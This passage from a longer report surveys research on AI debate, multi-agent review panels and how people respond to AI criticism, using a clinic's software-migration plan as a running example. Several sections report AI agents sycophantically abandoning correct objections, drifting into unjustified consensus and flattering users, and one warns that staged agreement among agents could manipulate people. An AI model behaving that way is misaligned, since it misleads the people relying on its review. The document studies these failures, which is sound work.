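Further replies again added almost nothing. In the combinations that improved, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure for this kind of task, in which one model answers, another criticises it once, and the judge decides. They hope debate will also help with long-term planning, but they did not test this.

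### People and models as judges

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) reported on human and AI judges of the same debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as early supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters knew more about the subject than the judges did but, unlike in the story experiments, had no hidden text.

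Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but changed little after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages appear to come from groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

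For AI judges, the results depended on the model. When the researchers gave the judges no prior opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A manager who has a third model judge the debate could therefore get a worse answer than that model would have given without the debate.

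### Judging an answer and judging a plan

Each judge in these experiments chose between two options, one of which the researchers knew to be correct. The clinic's plan, by contrast, has four faults and several sound steps. "Should the clinic make the move this weekend?" has a yes-or-no answer, but the manager would not know what to fix after a "no". The question also leaves out a third possibility, such as asking the old supplier for another week of access. Researchers can score a judge by the share of correct verdicts, but scoring a review of a plan also requires measuring recall and precision, because the manager has to know which faults are real.

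A narrower question makes the verdict clearer but can hide other faults in the plan. If the models debate whether the import will finish on Sunday, mentioning the reminders would help neither side, so the manager could judge the debate correctly and still lose the reminders.

The judge's incentives also differ. Michael and colleagues rewarded their judges for giving a high probability to the correct answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. The clinic's manager may want the plan to survive, and can stop the debate as soon as the defender says something reassuring. Even neutral judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge changes sides, a rule the manager could adopt.

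Michael and colleagues also point out that the right answer to a real user's question can depend on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking, which the debaters would have to know or ask about. They warn that a debater could use that discussion to get the user to accept a misleading version of the question. For example, the defender might persuade the manager that the move succeeds if the clinic opens on time on Monday, a standard that would not count losing every patient's reminders as a failure.

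### Splitting the clinic's plan into claims

Debating individual claims instead of the whole plan can avoid some of these problems. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how to split up a conference schedule. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and asks a model for the records needed to check each one. The organiser can reject the schedule after one failed check, but a passed check gives little evidence about the other requirements.

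Suppose the list has J requirements and the organiser picks one at random each time, without keeping track of earlier picks. If one requirement is broken and the organiser makes no mistakes, the chance that m checks all miss it is:

(1 − 1/J)^m

With 20 requirements, the manager would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Checking all 20 once would be quicker and certain to find it, so the manager should do that with a plan as short as the clinic's. Random checks make more sense when each one has a good chance of exposing an error.

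For a long list, an opponent could save the organiser much of this work. Zhang and colleagues use only one model, but a second model that had found the overlapping sessions could name them, and the organiser would need to make just one check. Irving and his co-authors expected debate to have this advantage.

Zhang and colleagues limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false, and their guarantees cover only the requirements on the list. They tested it on quiz questions, with a model taking the user's place. Some parts of the clinic's plan fit these limits better than others.

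| Claim to debate | What would settle it | Is debate suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| The import will finish by midnight on Sunday. | Arithmetic, and the supplier's answer about the speed limit | Yes |
| Reception staff will know the new system when the clinic opens on Monday. | The order of the steps | Yes |
| The export file includes the reminders. | Opening the file | No, because neither model has seen it |
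| The clinic could cope if the new system failed on Monday. | The old contract, and knowledge of how the clinic works | Partly |
| Staying open on weekdays is worth the overtime. | The clinic's priorities | Only to set out the costs and benefits |
| The plan leaves out nothing important. | One omission would disprove it, but nothing would prove it | Only if the opponent can name an omission |

The opponent would calculate that the import takes 30 hours, and the defender might reply that the speed limit applies to each connection separately. Neither model has the information to confirm this, and the manager should not choose the one that sounds more confident. But the debate reduced the disagreement to a single question that the supplier can answer. Unlike the judges in the experiments, who had to pick a side, the manager can wait for the supplier's reply.

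A debate about the reminders would be less useful. One model could argue that export files normally include reminders and the other that they often do not, and both could be right about exports in general. The manager would learn more by opening the file before the contract ends on Friday.

The lack of a way back to the old system raises both a question of fact and a decision. The contract can show whether the clinic loses access on Friday. Whether the clinic should accept that risk depends on how much disruption it could tolerate and what another week would cost. Two models could set out both considerations, but the user's verdict for either model would not make the decision correct.

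The claim that a plan is missing nothing is the hardest to debate, because the opponent has to think of the omission first. If the assistant that wrote the plan also writes the list of claims, it may leave out the same things again. It is probably better to start with an ordinary critic, check whatever is easy to check, and save debate for the objections still in dispute.

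## Panels of agents that drift into agreement

In a panel, several agents with different roles or underlying models each review the plan, read one another's comments and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote or a summarising agent then produces a single verdict. The agents may settle their disagreements before the manager reads anything, whereas in a debate the manager sees where the two models disagree.

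Suppose the clinic's panel has three agents, one each for timing, money and staffing. In the first round, the timing agent writes that the import needs 30 hours and Sunday has only 24. The money agent finds the overtime affordable, and the staffing agent approves of staying open on weekdays. After reading these comments, the timing agent decides the import is manageable if somebody watches it closely. The panel approves the plan unanimously, and its summary recommends "monitoring progress on Sunday". Even if the timing agent had kept its objection, it would have lost the vote two to one, and a bland summary might have mentioned only "some concerns about timing".

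The manager could instead collect the three first-round reviews and stop there. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes how this differs from a discussion when questions have fixed answers. In both, the agents first answer alone, and the most common answer wins at the end. In a discussion, they also see everyone's previous answers and revise their own for several rounds before the vote. The effect of the discussion is therefore the difference between votes taken before and after it.

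### The claim that discussion improves answers

Much of the case for panels goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In that study, three copies of an early ChatGPT model answered a question, read each other's answers and updated their own, usually over two rounds. On arithmetic, one copy alone was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and a discussion 82%. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the difference between the vote and the discussion could be due to chance. Sometimes all the copies started out wrong and still reached the right answer, which a vote on their first answers could not have done.

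The copies also wrote more accurate biographies of computer scientists after a discussion, partly because they left out facts they disagreed on. This works for biographies because a claim that only one copy makes is often invented. In a review of a plan, it could remove an important objection that only one copy raised. Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts encouraging them to be stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

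Later comparisons were less favourable. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) summarises research in which copies of one model, given the same computing budget, often did no better by discussing than by voting. One explanation it cites treats discussion as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. On this account, agents change their minds, but on average the right answer gains no support. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), five copies of a mid-sized Qwen model scored within one percentage point of a simple vote on three sets of questions, whether they discussed for two, three or five rounds.

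An agent may also change its answer just because someone asked it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the influence of other agents, using five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On questions where the copies had disagreed, 37% of answers changed when each copy reconsidered alone. Individual accuracy on these questions was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time either way, because discussion corrected 107 votes and made another 107 wrong. Discussion also used 57% more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

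Influence did some good in this experiment. After the researchers adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer, wrong agents with a correct peer adopted the right answer about 40% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong answer about 32% of the time. But a lone correct agent persuades few others. Hao and colleagues constructed groups of four peers with a known number of correct answers and measured the accuracy of an agent that read those answers. Its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The clinic's timing agent is like the one correct peer.

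### Disagreement collapse

Disagreement collapse means that agents with different answers come to agree without a good reason, often on the wrong answer. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measure it on questions where the agents begin by disagreeing and at least one is right:

collapse rate = such questions that do not end with every agent right / all such questions

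Panels of two or three agents, using Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered general-knowledge and common-sense questions. Without a judge, the collapse rate was between 55% and 86% for pairs and between 27% and 52% for groups of three. When a judge model picked the answer, the rate was between 36% and 46% for pairs and between 31% and 59% for groups of three.

These rates overstate how often panels lost a correct answer, because the formula also counts panels without a judge that still disagreed at the end. For a plan, an unresolved disagreement can be a good result if the manager hears about it. The rates also leave out the many questions on which the agents agreed from the start. For two Llama agents on the general-knowledge test, collapse affected about 10% of all questions.

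To see whether sycophancy was responsible, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the common-sense panels, the score correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned a correct answer. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring itself, which treated changing an answer to match others as a sign of sycophancy. For judges, sycophancy correlated with the collapse rate at 0.64.

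The researchers also set sycophancy directly, with eight standing instructions. These ranged from a level 1 "troublemaker", which put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to a level 8 "peacemaker", which tried to please the other agents at the expense of accuracy. Changing the judge's level made little difference to the results, and accuracy on common-sense questions stayed at around 86% to 87%. The correlation of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence that a less sycophantic judge would prevent collapse. Something else about the panels, such as how persuasively the debaters argued, could have raised both figures.

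The debaters' levels mattered somewhat more. Pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on common-sense questions, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and did best when both were troublemakers. Groups of three did best with one peacemaker with troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures because some cooperation lets agents adopt a correct answer. The evidence against using only peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for including one, because Yao and colleagues chose the best of dozens of combinations and most of the differences were small. Their troublemaker was also free to agree, unlike a devil's advocate.

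### When a weak agent persuades a strong one

A manager who adds cheaper models to a panel can't count on a strong one to correct them. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), weaker models often swayed stronger ones. The researchers formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini (the strongest), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (the weakest), and compared votes before and after two rounds of discussion.

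A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost between 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy on each of three tests, even though two of its three agents were the stronger model. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent, the losses were at most 2.2 points and could be due to chance. All ten groups lost accuracy on common-sense questions, but six gained on school mathematics. The group with one agent of each kind gained 3.4 points on school mathematics and 5.6 on general knowledge. Arithmetic may be easier to discuss because agents can check each other's working, as the clinic's agents could check the 30 hours.

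Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

Knowing which agent is the expert does not solve the problem either. Pappu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when told who the expert was. The teams sought a compromise between members' views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. Compromise did protect them against members that deliberately gave bad input. But it doesn't help when one agent says Sunday is long enough for the import and another says the import needs 30 hours, because starting an hour earlier would still leave too little time.

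### Ten agents, together and apart

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested more directly whether agents should talk to each other at all. Each team had ten identical agents built on one of three small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B). The teams worked on mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers and on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

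In the discussion condition, each agent answered, then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine. In isolated self-correction, each agent also revised twice but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents were shown reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone would affect their answers. All three conditions ended in a vote, so the isolated teams worked like pools of separate reviewers.

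| Model and task | At least one agent right, apart | At least one agent right, together | Team's vote right, apart | Team's vote right, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 70.3% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 67.0% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 54.7% | 48.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 87.7% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral, multiple choice | 88.0% | 81.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
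| Llama, multiple choice | 89.3% | 69.3% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

The isolated teams' votes were more accurate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, because every agent had to read what nine others wrote. A single Qwen agent that could check its work also did better than the discussing team on multiple choice. It scored 66.7% with about 600 tokens, while the team scored 60.7% with about 17,400.

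Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways discussion fails. The first is sycophantic conformity, where agents adopt the most common answer. The highest rate they report is 85.5%, for Qwen on multiple-choice questions. That figure is hard to interpret because 81.7% of agents in the isolated Qwen teams also ended on the same answer. The difference is clearer on mathematics, where agreement among Qwen agents rose from 73.0% when they worked separately to 83.5% when they worked together.

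The second failure is contextual fragility, where the extra text disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral agents with a correct answer to a mathematics problem abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. In 100 cases, a Ministral team solved a problem when its agents worked separately but failed when they discussed it. In 56 of those cases, most of the agents had been right before the discussion began.

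In the third failure, consensus collapse, at least one agent still has the right answer, but the team votes for a wrong one. When teams of Ministral agents discussed mathematics problems, at least one agent had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team voted for it only 20.7% of the time, a gap of 32.3 points. Separating the agents does not prevent this failure because, as the table shows, teams also vote against right answers when their agents work alone.

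The first two columns of figures may matter more for a plan than the last two, because a manager can act on a lone objection. Those two columns show that discussion left fewer correct answers to find. Lucky guesses probably helped the isolated agents on the multiple-choice questions, but the same pattern appears on the mathematics problems, which had no answer options.

### Newer models and different information

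These experiments used small or old models without assigned roles, and current models may conform less. A preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna found even more conformity in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. But *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found that recent models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, changed their positions very little during discussions. On 50 opinion questions, agents ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

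The instructions did change how agreeable the agents sounded. When Qian told agents to seek common ground, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to stress-test positions. A panel of such models might still object to the import but express so much agreement that the summariser leaves the objection out. The questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether the agents were right to keep their positions.

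Some designs make discussion useful. In the programming tests described earlier, a reviewer and critic that challenged each other's comments did better than two independent reviewers whose comments were pooled. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) tests a method that passes on a diverse selection of messages instead of all of them. In one set of twelve comparisons, this method beat a majority vote in eight, by up to 6.5 points, and lost in four, by up to 7.4. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* notes that other recent designs let agents check claims with tools. An agent can use a calculator or the supplier's manual to settle a dispute about the import that another opinion could not settle.

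Discussion is also more useful when agents know different things. Suppose one agent has read in the clinic's contract that access ends on Friday, and another has read in the old supplier's manual that reminders need a separate export, ordered three days ahead. The agents need both facts to work out that the clinic must order the export by Tuesday.

People often fail at tasks like this. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, in which groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member had. Models have trouble too. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) saw models fail consistently in their first tests, then built a set of 65 such tasks, including some on organisational planning, for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. If the contract and the manual fit into one context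 window, giving both to every reviewer is probably safer than relying on the reviewers to tell each other what they know.

### Votes, summaries and supported objections

A majority vote works well when most voters are right. Finding faults is different, because an agent that never thought about the import counts as a vote that the import is fine. If each of three agents finds a given fault with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least two find it is:

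3r²(1 − r) + r³

If three agents judge independently and each finds less than 50% of the faults, a majority vote reports fewer faults than one agent working alone. With a recall of 40%, close to what Song measured for Claude and GPT-5.4, the majority would report only 35% of the faults, though the three agents together would find 78%.

As with two critics, pooling every objection brings in more false alarms. Suppose again that a plan has 2 faulty steps and 18 sound ones, and that each agent wrongly objects to 10% of the sound steps. For the last row of the table, suppose too that asking for support discards two-thirds of the false alarms and a tenth of the real faults found. All these rates are invented, and pooling would help less if the agents shared blind spots.

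| What reaches the manager | Real faults | False alarms | Share of complaints that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's objections | 0.8 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Objections that at least two of three agents make | 0.7 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Every objection from three agents | 1.6 | 4.9 | 24% |
| Every supported objection from three agents | 1.4 | 1.6 | 46% |

Under the last rule, an objection goes to the manager even if only one agent raised it, as long as it has support, such as the two figures for the import. Objections about the reminders need a looser standard because no agent has seen the file. For these, an agent can name the step that depends on the file and ask whether anyone has checked it.

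Another agent can remove an objection only by refuting it, as in the revised instructions for Adversarial Review. Saying that "the other reviewers consider the schedule realistic" is not enough. The summariser can group duplicates and list the most serious faults first, but it has to keep the figures. It could also report how many agents raised each point, though a manager may then dismiss a correct objection because only one of three agents raised it.

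*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) builds a similar rule into software for business decisions. A majority cannot delete an objection just by outvoting it. The system marks each objection as open, answered, accepted as a remaining risk, rejected with a stated basis, or deferred by the human. Open objections and accepted risks go into a minority report, which gives the evidence for each and what would have to be true for it to change the recommendation.

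### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for private first reviews. The isolated teams in *The Cost of Consensus* kept more correct answers at lower cost, and the GPT-4o agents' votes were as accurate without discussion as with it. A panel already produces these reviews in its first round, so the manager only has to ask for them unedited. The manager would then see the timing agent's 30-hour figure even if the agent later withdrew the objection.

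Stopping after a few rounds saves money, but the evidence that it improves results is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that agents were least sycophantic in the first round and became more so in later ones, and they recommend stopping after two or three. But Du and colleagues saw further gains from more rounds, and the mid-sized Qwen agents did about equally well after two rounds and five.

Mixing models can help even without discussion. In *Multi-agent decision making*, a vote among Qwen, Falcon and Gemma models beat a vote among five copies of Qwen by about two points on each of the three sets of questions, although Falcon and Gemma may simply have been better than Qwen at some of them. When models do discuss their answers, the results from Wynn and colleagues are a reason to choose models of similar strength.

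Hiding who wrote each comment should make models less likely to favour text labelled as their own. But it does not hide how many agents agree, which seems to be the stronger influence. In the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents matched the most common answer more often than the answer listed first, which came from the most confident peer. Showing each Qwen agent only two peers instead of nine barely reduced conformity on mathematics, from 73% to 69%.

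Like single assistants, agents told to resist pressure may also resist good corrections. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that suppressed peer influence regardless of which answer was correct. It blocked both helpful and harmful changes and did not detectably improve accuracy. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses a more selective instruction that lets an agent change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning. If the agents still disagree, the system brings in new ones that have not read the discussion. Demanding evidence improved the code reviews described earlier, which is some reason to expect this kind of rule to help with plans.

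Preserved minority reports have hardly been tested. Manivannan tried the system on 12 invented cases to see how it revised a decision after a human changed something. It produced a valid new decision in six and abstained in the other six. The pilot did not compare decisions made with and without a minority report. For the clinic, the report could be a single line saying that one reviewer calculates the import needs 30 hours and nobody has shown otherwise.

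## How people respond to criticism from AI

The clinic's manager can learn from a minority report that the import needs 30 hours, but the clinic gains nothing unless the manager changes the schedule. The argument for a second reviewer has a fourth premise, which is that the user will hear the criticism and use it well, including by rejecting objections that are wrong.

### Four outcomes

When an objection arrives, the manager can revise the plan or keep it, and either choice may be right.

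| | The manager revises the plan | The manager keeps the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is valid: the import needs 30 hours | Rightly revising: the import gets enough time | Wrongly dismissing a valid objection: 12,000 records are missing at midnight |
| The objection is mistaken: the new system will not run on the clinic's computers | Wrongly giving up a sound plan: the clinic buys computers it does not need | Rightly keeping the plan: the move goes ahead on the old computers |

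Buying the computers would be overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Knowing whether the manager changed the plan is not enough to judge whether the manager responded well.

Whether criticism improves a plan depends on the user as much as on the critic. Suppose a critic raises V valid objections and M mistaken ones, and the user accepts a share d of the valid ones and a share e of the mistaken ones. The user then repairs dV faults and spoils eM sound steps. If a repair and a spoiled step matter equally, the review improves the plan only when:

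d / e > M / V

The critic in the earlier example reported 1.2 real faults and 3.6 false ones on average, so M / V is 3. Its user would have to accept valid objections more than three times as readily as mistaken ones. The requirement is looser if a needless change, such as an unnecessary phone call to the supplier, does little harm.

### How well people tell good advice from bad

Earlier studies of second opinions examined how extra advice changed people's reliance on a first AI recommendation, but did not directly address the pressure to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested that pressure in two experiments with 348 people. In the main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their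 partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple prediction program that was right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words. Before seeing advice, participants were right about 64% of the time.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. These gains are about two more correct predictions out of 50. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers did not help significantly more than one did on any task.

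Tsuchiya and Baba also measured how often people switched to the advisers' answer when it was right and how often they kept their own correct answer when the advisers were wrong. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share of correct answers that people gave up when the advisers were wrong.

| What the participant saw | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser: wrong answers corrected | 59% | 36% | 42% |
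| One adviser: right answers given up | 51% | 27% | 44% |
| Three advisers who agreed: wrong answers corrected | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Three advisers who agreed: right answers given up | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Two advisers against one: wrong answers corrected | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Two advisers against one: right answers given up | 40% | 25% | 35% |

Advice changed people's answers almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The ratio d / e was about 1.2 for a single adviser on income and at most about 1.3 in the table, far below the 3 that the imprecise critic would require. Accuracy still rose because the advisers were right more often than the participants, especially when all the advisers agreed.

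The participants had little to check the advice against, since a stranger's profile does not show whether age or education should count for more. The clinic's manager should be much better at judging the objection about the import, which can be checked with arithmetic, but perhaps not objections that require knowledge of medical software.

### Unanimous and divided panels

When all three advisers agreed, participants corrected more of their mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers. A single dissenter reduced both effects. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing users the minority view because dissent helped participants keep their correct answers, but it also left more of them with their original wrong answer.

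How far people should follow a divided panel depends on how independent its members are. If the advisers' errors were unrelated, the chance that the majority was right would depend only on the size of its lead:

odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^(majority − minority)

A majority of three to two would then be as reliable as one adviser, and four to one as reliable as three to none, but participants did not treat the majorities in each pair as equally reliable. The last three columns give the share of cases in which people switched from a different answer to the majority's.

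| Vote | Chance the majority is right, if errors are independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Visible disagreement seems to have made people discount the panels' advice more than the votes alone would justify. Participants became more accurate on all three tasks after advice from panels split four to one, but on none after advice from panels split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. On the income task, average confidence also fell after a three-to-two split, from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6.

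The real advisers were probably less independent than the table assumes, since they all learned from the same 500 cases. Whether they agreed also depended on the case rather than on random assignment, and the cases where they agreed may have been easier. On income and dating, participants were more confident about those cases before seeing any advice. The results suggest that dissent reduces conformity, but part of the difference could come from the cases.

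In the second experiment, giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty style did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. Some people still felt pressured, and one described an adviser called William as "a bit pushy".

### A lone objector, and agreement that spreads

In those experiments, participants had to resist a majority that disagreed with them. The clinic's panel is more likely to side with the manager, with one agent objecting to the import. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested this arrangement with 127 people from the UK and the US. Each participant stated an opinion and then discussed it with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds of group chat, once for a factual statement and once for a question of values.

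Some participants faced three agents who all opposed them. Others had two supporters and one opponent throughout. A third group started with the same mix, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Opinions on factual statements moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, and least when only one did. The difference between the group that faced constant opposition and the group whose supporters changed sides was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is medium to large. Opinions on questions of values moved less and showed no consistent pattern.

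The group whose supporters changed sides ended up about 0.77 standard deviations more confident than the group with a lone opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even if the underlying information stays the same. This is a particular risk with panels whose agents gradually come to agree. If the clinic's timing agent drops its objection in the second round, a manager following the discussion may become more confident in the plan, even though the import will take just as long.

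The agents opposed whatever the participant believed, so these results show how far agents can move people's opinions, not whether they move them towards the truth. Participants' comments suggest that they also judged whether the agents were independent. Some dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and were persuaded by the lone opponent when its reasoning was easier to verify. Others held their original opinion more strongly when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, because they suspected coordinated pressure. Three agents that all write "the import is too slow" may therefore persuade the manager less than one that shows the calculation and answers the manager's reply.

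Lee and Lee propose showing users whether the agents share sources and briefly recording why an agent changed its position. They also warn that a company could stage agreement among agents to push people towards a product or a political view. For instance, a supplier's website could offer the clinic five advisers described as independent that all run on the same instructions.

### Wanting a challenge and trusting agreement

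People often say they want criticism. In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees of a large technology company. Each brought a current or recent problem from their own work, which is closer to the clinic's situation than making predictions about strangers. They discussed it with three GPT-4 agents in the roles of designer, engineer and machine-learning researcher, and could ask a fourth agent for a summary.

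Participants valued colleagues who challenged them and wanted the same from the tool. One wondered, "would it ever go like that's a bad idea?" But they trusted the agents mainly when the suggestions matched solutions they were already considering. When a suggestion was new to them, they wanted a source or an explanation first.

People can reasonably ask an AI for the source of its criticism. Participants knew their colleagues' track records, but one data scientist said she could not judge an AI's perspective without knowing about its training and instructions. It is harder to defend a manager who accepts "the plan looks fine" at once but demands proof that the import needs 30 hours, because the approval deserves the same scrutiny as the criticism.

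The study cannot show whether the participants would have accepted real criticism, because they received very little. Adavi and colleagues told the agents to build on one another's replies in a "yes, and" style, which kept disagreement to a minimum. The participants also worked for a company that makes AI tools, and the interviews date from July and August 2024. Models and habits have changed since then.

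Naveed and Fain measured how people rate an assistant that disagrees with them. Besides running the email experiment described earlier, they had 200 people discuss three policy statements, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model: the ordinary version, one instructed to put accuracy first, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. Participants then rated their assistant on five-point scales.

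The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. For respect it averaged 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any measure. People seem to penalise an assistant for disagreeing more than they reward it for extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary model already agrees so often.

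Although people rated the accuracy-first version lower, they changed their opinion roughly as often with it (about 36% of discussions) as with the ordinary version (38%), and the difference could easily be chance. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall test across all four versions fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Lower confidence could help a manager whose plan has a serious fault, but these policy questions had no correct answer, so there is no way to tell whether the doubt was justified.

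Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreeing from the effect of a cooler tone. If tone is responsible, developers could make a critic more likeable without weakening its objections.

Exposure to opposing views can still reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Adavi and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which this happened when people searched for information on controversial issues with the help of several debating agents. A person researching a public controversy has usually invested less in the answer than a manager has in a plan, so the effect may be weaker at the clinic.

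### Bringing a fact to light and acting on it

A group can hear everything it needs to know and still make the wrong decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a university post. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Before the discussion, each participant saw only some of the ratings, and each one's set favoured a different candidate.

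In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat and stepped in when it judged help was needed. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate if the group was agreeing too quickly. It wrote to everyone together in half of these groups and to each member privately in the other half. The model was not told which candidate was best.

| Arrangement | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate, out of six |
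|---|---|---|
| No model | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

Only the groups that received shared messages revealed significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without a model. The groups with private messages did equally well, so they may have made better use of what they heard. They also spent less of the discussion repeating what everyone already knew. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model got groups to share more but did not reliably improve their decisions.

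Part of the improvement may come from better coordination among group members. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a model had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Some groups without a model may have had a majority for the best candidate but failed to persuade the last member. The experiment therefore shows that facilitation helped groups reach a correct joint decision, but not how much of this came from better judgement and how much from greater willingness to agree.

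The same distinction applies to a single user. The chance that a fault gets fixed is:

P(fixed) = P(someone raises it) × P(the user acts on it, once raised)

If a critic raises 60% of a plan's faults and the manager acts on half of them, the clinic fixes 30%. A critic that raises 80% would increase this to 40%. With the original critic, a manager who acted on 80% of the faults raised would increase it to 48%. For the reminders, acting could mean writing down that a named person will open the export file by noon on Friday. If a receptionist only mentioned at a meeting that reminders disappeared last time, everyone could agree that this was worrying and still nobody might open the file.

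### What criticism costs the user

Checking objections takes time (about 24 minutes for one critic's complaints in the earlier example), and following several agents takes mental effort. One participant in the interviews by Adavi and colleagues worried about keeping up with everyone, and nearly all participants spent more than half of the conversation with a single agent. Lee and Lee argue that designers should make quick agreement harder when the stakes are high and intervene less when they are low. They suggest, for example, asking the user for a reason or briefly withholding the other agents' verdicts.

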